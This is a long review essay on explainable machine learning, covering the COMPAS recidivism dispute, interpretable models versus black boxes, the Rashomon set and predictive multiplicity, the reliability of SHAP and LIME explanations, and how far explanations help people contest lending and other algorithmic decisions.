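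By this estimate, ageing from 18 to 24 lowers the violence score by about 0.9, and the next twenty years lower it by only 1.1. ProPublica's formula puts everyone under 25 in one band, so it treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike. The median age in the data was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If black defendants are also younger within a band, the regression can attribute to race the part of their score that COMPAS based on age. Rudin's earlier paper and the 2018 preprint by Rudin, Wang and Coker incorrectly describe ProPublica's treatment of age as linear. The published version correctly refers to three bands, and the objection applies to those too.

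Rudin, Wang and Coker then subtracted the age curve from each general score and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.506 for one method and from 0.533 to 0.524 for another. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

But their conclusion also rests on an outside model of COMPAS. They lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on drug use, both of which they expected to correlate strongly with race. A score that uses such items could put black defendants at a disadvantage even if it doesn't include race. A small gain in accuracy is also compatible with a modest average gap between groups. They cite another study that searched all the models that approximate COMPAS well and found that some depend on race much more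 than others.

Northpointe's reply supported Rudin, Wang and Coker on age. Their 2020 paper, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quotes the company as calling the guide's formula a "clearly informal description" that leaves out transformations of the variables. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin, Wang and Coker switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between the score and criminal history. Both outside attempts to explain COMPAS had therefore each relied on an assumption that Northpointe could have corrected immediately.

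ProPublica's other main finding, which does not depend on the regression, is that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by three criminologists, both reject the conclusion that this is racial bias. Rudin, Wang and Coker show that a rule based only on age, which predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger, also makes this error more often for black defendants, by about 10 percentage points. They say this rule is as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the gap for COMPAS is about 21 points, so age alone accounts for only part of it.

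### The charge of insincerity

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call explanation software "insincere-by-design" because its reasons come from a second algorithm and may have played no part in the decision. A person's stated reason is sincere if it is the one they acted on. A program has no intention to deceive, so the charge is that the stated reason is not the rule the model applied. Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a similar point in 2021 in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, warning that doctors would gain only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

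Babic and Cohen list three consequences of giving someone a merely plausible reason for a decision. The person may change the wrong thing before trying again. She also does not learn the actual reason, which was supposed to give her grounds for trust. And nobody can judge whether the decision deserves blame without knowing what it was based on. According to Nicholson Price's 2025 review of the article for Jotwell, Babic and Cohen also argue that trust is likely to suffer if people compare their explanations and find that the same system gave them different rules.

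The lending example supports the first complaint for feature attributions, since Models A and B produced the same SHAP values but required different action. The complaint is weaker against confirmed counterfactuals. The COMPAS dispute illustrates the third complaint. A surrogate can misrepresent whether a model is racist, in either direction.

Babic and Cohen only partly agree with Rudin. They accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, and they want organisations to choose openly between accuracy and interpretability. Babic, Gerke and colleagues would require an interpretable model to decide which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires reasons that are known in advance. For software that detects irregular heartbeats, they would accept a more accurate black box with no explanation and have regulators rely on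 clinical trials. They note that doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing the details of the trials.

### Whether interpretable models lose accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for tables whose columns mean something, such as age or number of arrests. For the Broward County data, a program called CORELS produced this complete model:

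- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n}+\lambda\times(\text{number of rules in } f)$$

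where $n$ is the number of training cases. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing the error by at least one percentage point. The search took less than a minute. According to Rudin, the list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

The list can be criticised for ignoring everything about a person except age, sex and past offences. Rudin replies that these omissions are visible, so a judge who reads the list can allow for them. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. An interpretable model can still be wrong about people, but its users can see what rule it applied.

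More flexible methods did little better on the same data. In the preprint by Rudin, Wang and Coker, logistic regression was wrong about re-arrest in 33.0% of cases, compared with 32.1%, 31.2% and 29.8% for three more complex methods. A gap of three points could matter, but the best method's error rose to 31.3% when it was also given race, so some of the difference may be noise. For violent crime, all four methods were wrong in about 16% of cases. A rule that always predicted "no" would have done roughly as well, because about 16% of the people in ProPublica's sample for violent crime were arrested for such an offence. Simple and complex models can have similar error rates because neither predicts much. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, also warn against using this dataset as a benchmark without considering the complexities of criminal justice.

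Rudin also cites evidence from other fields. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and one won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again, which is easier with a model people can follow.

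Images are a harder case. Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was built from. The comparisons are a real part of its computation, but only the last stage. An ordinary deep network does the earlier processing, so a user can see which patches the model matched but not why it scored them as similar. Babic, Gerke and colleagues expect simpler models to lose accuracy on images and genetic sequences, where each case has an enormous number of inputs. For text, the strongest models are large neural networks, and none of Rudin's interpretable examples rivals them.

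### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name Rashomon, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is below a chosen threshold. If $L$ measures error, $f^*$ is the best model in a family $\mathcal F$ and $\epsilon$ is the extra error that counts as negligible, the set is

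$$\{f\in\mathcal F:\;L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

When the outcome is noisy, as re-arrest is, no model can predict it closely, and many models perform nearly as well as the best one. If this set of near-best models is large enough, it contains clusters of similar functions. A simpler function can often approximate the members of a cluster, which places it in the set too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which an analyst can prove that such a model exists before looking for it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise also forces analysts to use simpler families of models. As a rough test of the set's size, an analyst can run several very different algorithms. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

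The theory has two gaps. A "simple" model here is one from a smaller mathematical family, such as polynomials of lower degree, and people may still be unable to follow it. The theory also gives less reason to expect that a simple model will be accurate when there is little noise. For example, the species of a bird in a clear photograph is rarely in doubt, so far fewer models may come close to the best.

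A large Rashomon set also has an awkward consequence. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) separates cases in which equally good models give the same predictions for different reasons from cases in which their predictions conflict. The second situation is predictive multiplicity. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) defines it as the existence of a model $g$ such that

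$$L(g)-L(f^*)\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad g(x_i)\neq f^*(x_i)\ \text{for at least one person } i$$

Predictive multiplicity has two common measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the organisation switched to one competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competing model. Suppose a lender with 100 applicants could replace its model with either of two competitors. If one would reverse the decisions for three applicants and the other for two different applicants, the discrepancy is 3% and the ambiguity is 5%. Models that produce the same yes-or-no decisions can still assign different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two such models assign the same person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%.

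When there are many good models, one of them is likely to be interpretable, but the choice among them is also partly arbitrary. Some writers treat this arbitrariness as a ground for reversing individual decisions. Using an interpretable model does not remove it. A defendant who reads the CORELS list can see exactly which rule flagged him as high risk, but an equally accurate list might not have flagged him.

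### Size and secrecy

Interpretable types of model can become too large to follow. Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and that older methods may build a decision tree with 200 conditions when one with five would be as accurate. She therefore treats interpretability as a matter of degree and holds that each field must define it. This is sensible, but it makes her claim about accuracy harder to test, because a looser definition lets more models count as interpretable.

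Small models also offer fewer opportunities for typing errors. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of answers and COMPAS needs more than 130 of them, over half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that the risk score does not use most of the 137 items, and Rudin, Wang and Coker accept that the violence score uses at most 26. At the same 1% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake is about 23% with 26 items and about 3% with the three facts that CORELS needs.

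Even a simple model can be a black box if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin infers from Northpointe's documentation that COMPAS may be simple enough to count as an interpretable model if the company published it. Northpointe says that the agencies that use COMPAS can see all its variables and scoring rules, but that does not help defendants. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score even though its calculation was a trade secret. A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to publish a formula that anyone could calculate by hand.

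Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid deploying a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that the stricter rule, applied too widely, could drive companies away from work that would benefit the public.

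## The view that approximate explanations are good enough

Other writers accept that post-hoc explanations are inexact but defend them as useful. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) grant that these methods do not replicate a medical AI system's reasoning, but argue that they can still help doctors catch more of a model's mistakes, better understand how it behaves and justify the decisions they base on it.

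They also reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that the black-box problem is a single problem with a single solution. A doctor may struggle to justify relying on a model, to notice that it discriminates, or to settle a disagreement with it. An explanation may help with only one of these difficulties, and in their view that does not make it worthless.

### What each benefit requires of fidelity

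The evidence for better accuracy comes from an experiment by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with a model's help. Radiologists who also saw which regions of the image had influenced the model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its output. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other trials have had less encouraging results, and Hatherley and colleagues ask for more research on when explanations help.

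This gain in accuracy requires little fidelity to the model. The highlighted regions only have to look recognisably different to a radiologist when the model is wrong. If the highlighting falls on a rib, the radiologist may rightly distrust the output, whether or not the rib determined the score. The gain therefore shows that the display was useful, but not that it described the model correctly.

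The second benefit is functional understanding, or knowing what a system does without knowing how it does it. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output. They argue that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the model and can better judge how much weight to give it. Functional understanding requires much more fidelity, because the explanation has to match the model across all the changes the doctor has in mind. SHAP can fail to provide that match even when it is calculated exactly, as the lending example with Models A and B showed.

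The third benefit is help with justification. Hatherley and colleagues accept that an explanation may not show that an output is correct. They suggest combining it with "institutional explanations", which cover how the developers designed the system, how they tried to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Doctors would also receive information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. But most of the justification would then come from this other information. For example, a doctor could cite a model's error rate on similar patients without having seen an explanation of its output.

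They add that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. A manager may reject a proposal because it threatens her own role but cite a lack of money, which is still a good reason to reject it. They concede that such a justification is an unreliable guide to action, because the manager would still say no if the money were found. Similarly, a borrower who raises her income after a lender wrongly names it as the reason for refusal may still be refused.

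Hatherley and colleagues also ask why software should meet a higher standard than people. Experts often give inaccurate accounts of how they reached a judgment, and these accounts can be biased or inspire too much confidence, yet medicine relies on them. Oh makes the same comparison but notes that researchers can examine a model's internal states systematically, which they cannot do with a human mind. This difference partly answers the question, because a hospital can alter an input and run the model again, and therefore has less excuse for relying on an unchecked explanation.

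### The argument from idealisation

A more general defence is that scientists learn from models they know to be false. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that idealisations, simulations and thought experiments misrepresent things but still help scientists understand them. Páez concludes that the devices people use to understand black boxes "need not be truthful representations of the models" either.

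An idealisation is a deliberate distortion in a model or theory. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) contrasts one that works with one that did not. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a pollution model that assumed nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption made the calculation easier, but it put too much of the blame on farms and did not last. Both models contain falsehoods, so the problem with the Dutch model must be something more than falsehood.

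Sullivan explains the difference using the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Another philosopher, Will Fleisher, argues that feature attributions are idealisations of this kind, because they simplify the black box and pick out the features that made the difference. Sullivan objects that this describes what the methods are meant to do, and that someone still has to check whether they do it.

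She proposes several possible checks. The strictest requires the surrogate to give the same output as the black box for every input. LIME and SHAP do not pass it. In one comparison that she cites, even the best explanation method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Another check, which she calls elimination, looks at one decision. If $b$ is the black box, $X$ the full set of input features and $I_e$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, it requires

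$$b(X\setminus Y)=b(X)\quad\text{for every } Y\subseteq I_e$$

Removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features must leave the decision unchanged. Sullivan knows of no experiment that has tested explanation methods this way.

The lending example shows how elimination works and why passing it may not be enough. The applicant is unsound on both income and debt. Suppose an explanation names debt as the reason for her refusal and treats income as irrelevant. To test this by elimination, we replace her income with a sound one. Under Model B, her score rises to 0.5 and the lender approves her, so income did matter and the explanation fails. Under Model A, her score stays at 0 and the explanation passes, because her debt was enough for the refusal. But she needs to know what would be enough for an approval, and if she clears only her debt, Model A will still refuse her because of her income.

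Sullivan starts by asking what an explanation is for, because a distortion that is harmless to an engineer looking for faults may mislead someone who wants a different decision. She applies the same question to counterfactuals. Their defenders say they cannot be false, because they come from the black box itself, but a program still has to choose which of many possible changes to present as the relevant one.

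### Who knows where the explanation is wrong?

Oh defends approximate explanations with what he calls bounded factivity. This relaxes factivity, the requirement that an explanation be entirely true, to require truth only within stated limits. Users must also have "awareness of departure", meaning they know where and how the explanation differs from its target.

Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein, Ziegler and colleagues, who trained neural networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue. The explanations suggested, among other things, that fat cells close to the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones, might be important. The researchers then measured the distances and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. The approximation did no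 harm here because the evidence for the difference is the measurement, which would be valid even if the explanations were wrong about how the network worked.

A borrower who is refused a loan cannot run a follow-up study. She gets a few reasons but no copy of the model, and she usually does not know how well the reasons match it. The lender's data scientists could find out where the explanation fails, but this would help her only if they told her in a form she could use. Oh does not claim that his argument covers her case. He is writing about models that assist scientific research, and he assumes that researchers have access to them, which excludes proprietary systems. He also admits that he has not made the "bounds" measurable.

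A busy clinician may know that the highlighted regions on an X-ray are approximate, but this does not tell her whether they are wrong for the patient in front of her. Sullivan makes a related point about the gas law, which succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealises. Many people who receive explanations of AI systems do not know in any detail how machine learning works.

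Explanations can mislead users even if nobody intends it. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces misleading explanations to technical limitations, human biases and organisations' priorities as well as to malice. Adding technical detail does not necessarily help. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, describes a dilemma between faithful explanations that nobody can use and user-friendly ones only loosely connected to what the model did. For the idealisation defence to work, an explanation must avoid both faults and make its own errors clear to the reader.

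Oh also argues that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so accepting one is much like accepting an approximate explanation of a black box. The two still differ for an affected person, because an interpretable model is the rule the lender used, whereas an approximate explanation may misstate the rule the lender used.

### From the model to the world

Oh's later work with Helen Jin limits this defence, because even a perfect explanation of an accurate model would not reveal a phenomenon's mechanism. Oh and Jin analyse the problem as a chain of approximations:

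$$f\;\leftarrow\;h^*\;\leftarrow\;g^*$$

Here $f$ is the real phenomenon, such as the relation between a disease and its visible signs. The model $h^*$ approximates $f$, and the explanation $g^*$ approximates $h^*$. If $h^*$ approximates $f$ well, scientists have some reason to believe the model's next prediction, and if $g^*$ approximates $h^*$ well, they have a correct description of the model. Even together, these results do not justify a claim about how $f$ works.

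They develop the argument through three cases, the first of which is real. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays and performed well on held-out data. Explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers correlated with the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations were faithful, but they presented the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung. To recognise that only the cloudy areas were signs of disease, the researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists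 look for.

In the second case, the misleading feature predicts correctly in every available test. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can reach. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs will then make the same predictions, however much data the researchers collect. Data from a ward that positions all its patients identically could reveal the difference, but researchers would need to know about imaging practice to look for such a ward.

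In the third case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Even then, it may produce the right answers by a different mechanism, as a quartz clock can keep perfect time although its crystal has nothing in common with the Earth's rotation. If a scientist's model happened to share the phenomenon's mechanism, her beliefs about that mechanism would be true only by luck, since she would have had the same evidence if the mechanisms had differed. She could restrict the model in advance to mechanisms she considers realistic, but Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge would then come from her assumption and not from the explanation.

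They therefore distinguish two kinds of claim, using terms from Sullivan's earlier work. A how-possibly claim describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually claim states that it does. Oh's 2024 paper illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows how individual preferences could divide a city. Only evidence from real cities can show that preferences did divide them. Oh and Jin conclude that an explained model cannot establish a how-actually claim by itself. Even a how-possibly claim deserves attention only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems or can be tested. By this standard, the diabetes study established that islets and fat cells are closer together in patients. Its suggestion that the fat cells affect the islets through local chemical signals is still a how-possibly claim.

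The third case is convincing about mechanisms but less so about simpler questions. Researchers often want to know only whether an outcome rises or falls with some feature, or which features matter most. If a model matched the world on every input, a correct account of how its output varies would also describe how the outcome varies. Real models match the world only roughly, so how well their explanations answer these questions has to be tested by experiment.

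*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% treated the results as evidence about the world. Some read SHAP values as showing which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. These researchers had both the model and the data, so the finding counts against relying on users to be aware that explanations depart from the model.

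To see how often such readings go wrong, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets for which they knew the true process. They trained the best model they could find on each one and scored its explanations in two ways. The direction score is the share of tests in which the explanation and the true outcome respond in the same direction when a feature changes. The strength score compares the explanation's ranking of the features with the true ranking:

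$$1-\frac{6\sum_{j}\bigl(R_{\mathcal E}(j)-R_{\mathcal G}(j)\bigr)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $R_{\mathcal E}(j)$ is the rank of feature $j$ in the explanation, $R_{\mathcal G}(j)$ its true rank and $d$ the number of features. A perfect ranking scores 1. With five features, an explanation that swaps the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth scores 0.5.

Both methods scored well on average but much worse on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, as did LIME's direction score, which is little better than chance. More accurate models tended to have better explanations, but high accuracy did not guarantee good ones. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another, and found that SHAP could rank the same feature first for one model and eleventh out of 20 for another.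 Correlation between features was the main property of the data that made explanations less reliable.

The simulation favoured the explanations in two ways. The models received the features that drove the outcome, whereas real business data may lack some of them. Wang and colleagues also got the "true" SHAP ranking by applying SHAP to the simulated process, so they did not test whether SHAP measures importance sensibly.

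They suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations. Across the datasets, agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with the strength score, but only at 0.33 with the direction score. Agreement is therefore useful evidence that a ranking is right, but only weak evidence that the directions are. They recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They give the example of Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might help restaurants survive, then estimated the effects of those features with causal forests, a method designed for causal questions.

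## The view that people need evidence they can use to challenge a decision

Approximate explanations are easiest to defend when the people giving and receiving them want the same thing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such settings cooperative. Engineers debugging a model, scientists looking for hypotheses and companies building diagnostic software with doctors all benefit from the most informative explanation they can get. But a lender that refuses a loan benefits from an explanation that gives the applicant nothing to dispute. Bordt and colleagues call this setting adversarial and consider post-hoc explanations of single decisions pointless or even harmful there.

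### Many defensible explanations

A lender in this position can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. Bordt and colleagues showed this on standard datasets. They applied four explanation methods to one person's result from a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to capital gains. On a German dataset that describes loan applicants by 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

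The lender can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. Two models of the German data were about equally accurate, at 76% and 74%, but for a typical applicant on whom they agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that changed one model's decision also changed the other's. On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels. In an invented example with two population groups, changing the baseline from a person's own group to everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

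Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Many explanation methods test the model on inputs unlike any real person's, and researchers have shown that a provider can exploit this to hide what a model does without changing the decisions people get. A code review might catch this, but it could not show that the provider should have used a different, equally reasonable method, model or dataset. The experiments show how much freedom providers have to shape explanations, but not how often they use it to mislead anyone.

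Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can check an explanation doesn't need it. Checking whether the explanation matches the model requires running the model on other inputs, and an examiner who can do that can test the model for discrimination directly. They concede that such tests may look much like explanation methods, but they think it matters that the examiner, rather than the lender, designs them.

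### Recourse and contestation

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence would justify reversing a decision. They distinguish contestation from recourse, which has received far more technical research. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid. She wants to know what to change so that the lender approves her next time and she does repay. An applicant who contests a refusal believes she would have repaid, and wants the lender to reverse its decision although nothing about her has changed.

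A refusal can be wrong in two senses, both measured by the lender's own aims. Let $Y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is to lend exactly when $Y=1$. Nobody knows this in advance, so the lender sets a threshold $\tau$ and lends if the probability of repayment, given the applicant's features $x$, is above it:

$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(Y=1\mid X=x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

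Freiesleben and colleagues call this the epistemically correct decision. It may still be normatively incorrect, since some people with excellent records default and some with poor ones repay. The actual decision uses the model's estimate instead of the true probability, and the data on file instead of the true features. An error in the estimate or the data can make the decision epistemically incorrect.

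"Normative" here refers to the lender's own standards, which may not be morally right. A lender could follow them exactly and still discriminate, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside. They use the lender's standards because people settle most disputes by negotiation, not in court, and a lender committed to its standards should correct a decision that breaches them. This assumes more common interest between lender and applicant than Bordt and colleagues do. A lender loses business when it refuses someone who would have repaid, but that may cost it less than investigating complaints.

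### An error somewhere near the applicant

Supporters of explanations often argue that an applicant can compare them with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this with a decision tree trained on the same German loan data. The tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. It seems absurd that asking for slightly more should help, so the model has probably made a mistake. The explanations do not show whether the mistake is the refusal or the hypothetical approval. (The tree was an intentionally overfitted one. Its accuracy was 68% on data in which 70% of applicants are good risks, so it was a likely place to find absurdities.)

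They prove the general point with an invented lender. Each applicant has a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, which equals her true chance of repaying. The lender's threshold for approval is 50%, but its model wrongly estimates the chance as $2x$ up to 0.5 and as $2-2x$ above that. An applicant at 0.2 scores 0.4 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 would score 0.52 and get the loan. The model treats these similar people differently, but their true chances are 20% and 26%, so the refusal is right and the approval is wrong. A misleading slope is even weaker evidence of a wrong decision. Around 0.6, the model's score falls as $x$ rises, although the true chance of repaying increases, yet the model rightly approves everyone within 0.1 of that point.

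They reach the same conclusion about Anchors, a method from the creators of LIME. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision for inputs near the applicant's. If an anchor conflicts with a sound rule about who deserves a loan, the model must be wrong about someone who meets the conditions of both. However, Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample concerns an applicant who does not meet the common-sense rule. If she did, and the rule were correct, the model's decision about her would be wrong, but she would not need the anchor to discover this because the decision alone would contradict the rule.

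All these results depend on common sense being right, which it may not be. For example, a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can be almost identical applicants, but the lender has a legal reason to treat them differently.

### Three grounds for reversing one refusal

Suppose a lender approves people whose estimated chance of repayment is above 80%. Its model estimates 74% for one applicant, and the lender refuses her. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal.

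One is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that disagree about her. Suppose the lender retrains its model 100 times, varying only choices it has no reason to prefer, such as the random seed, and 40 versions approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 versions get it wrong. If the data about her are accurate, the chance that the lender's procedure produces an epistemically incorrect decision is therefore at least

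$$\min\{P(\text{approve}),\,P(\text{refuse})\}$$

or about 40%. This is only a lower bound. If all 100 versions refused her, the bound would be zero, but they could all be making the same mistake. Testing too few versions also hides disagreement. If the true split is half and half and the lender tests only two versions, the estimate is 0.5 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, which averages 0.25. To stop the lender from picking versions that agree, Freiesleben and colleagues want it to sample them at random, without regard to the applicant's data.

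Multiplicity seems to justify a review more clearly than a reversal. In the example, 60 versions still refuse the applicant, so the disagreement shows that the refusal was partly arbitrary but not that she should get the loan. A lender that reversed every refusal on which its models disagreed would lend more freely than it had chosen to.

She has a stronger case if her data are wrong. Suppose her file contains a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, and the model's estimate rises to 86% when she enters the correct figure. If the lender trusts its model, it has to accept the result for the correct data, which is an approval. To make this argument, she needs to see her file and have what-if access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of inputs she chooses.

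Finally, suppose that the file is correct and every version of the model refuses her. She has a signed contract for a better-paid job, but the model has no field for it. Perhaps 74% of people with her recorded features repay, but 90% of those who also have such a contract do. Freiesleben and colleagues call this neglected overruling evidence. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. Under this principle, beliefs should rest on all the evidence available. Since nobody can yet observe whether she will repay, such evidence is often the closest she can get to showing that the refusal is normatively incorrect.

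They support the principle with a theorem that the best possible model makes no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, when it has more features. As stated, the theorem holds in general only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose the lender with the 80% threshold considers a group of whom 85% would repay. It approves them all and is wrong about 15%. New evidence divides the group into two halves, of whom 100% and 70% would repay. The lender refuses the weaker half and is wrong about 70% of it, or 35% of the whole group. The lender makes more errors, but they cost less in total. A threshold of 80% makes sense only if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, so if turning away a good customer costs 1, the average cost per applicant falls from 0.60 to 0.35. The principle therefore holds for the cost of errors, but not always for their number.

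In practice, the lender has no estimate that accounts for the job contract, so the applicant has to argue that the contract matters and the two sides negotiate. She is also likely to submit only the evidence in her favour. Freiesleben and colleagues think the lender has the most reason to listen when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about her.

### When a counterfactual is enough to start a challenge

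Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence sufficient to overturn a decision from evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and should trigger a review, and they define contestability by the second. The applicant who could have had a slightly larger loan might well meet this standard, although she has not shown that her refusal was wrong.

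Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging a decision when the error is discrimination. If an employer's model rejected a man called Kenji but would have chosen him had he been white and otherwise the same, he has grounds for a challenge, even if one more year of experience would also have got him the job. But counterfactuals meant for recourse usually leave out characteristics such as race, so he would have to test race separately. Huang and Grote want combinations of characteristics tested too, because a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general. Five yes-or-no characteristics already give 31 combinations. And if the model does not take race as an input, nobody can test for discrimination by changing the race entry, even though the model may be using postcode as a substitute.

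A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual is useful to him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply.

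Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual will expose the mistake only if it happens to include that ratio. Showing her the record would be simpler. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual chosen by the decision-maker is rarely enough. They propose letting people test several of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model.

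### Evidence in legal cases

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) reviewed 168 lawsuits, regulatory actions and other formal challenges to algorithmic systems between 2012 and 2025 to examine how access to evidence relates to their outcomes. Challengers with full access had the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases. Those with partial access had outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data.

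| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, challengers with some access won 101 of 109 (93%), while those without any won 1 of 11 (9%). In that one case, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after political pressure. Good explanations made little difference, since challengers with access won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

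All six losses with full access were cases against online platforms, and Stewart attributes them to a US law that shields platforms from liability. Without them, the table gives 45 wins in 45 resolved cases, or 100%, rather than the 97% Stewart reports. An appendix gives the figure as 45 of 46, apparently because it includes the unresolved case. The paper's list of individual cases does not match the table either. Its entries add up to 94 wins in 101 resolved cases with some access and 1 win in 14 resolved cases without access. The gap between the two groups is about as large in the list as in the table.

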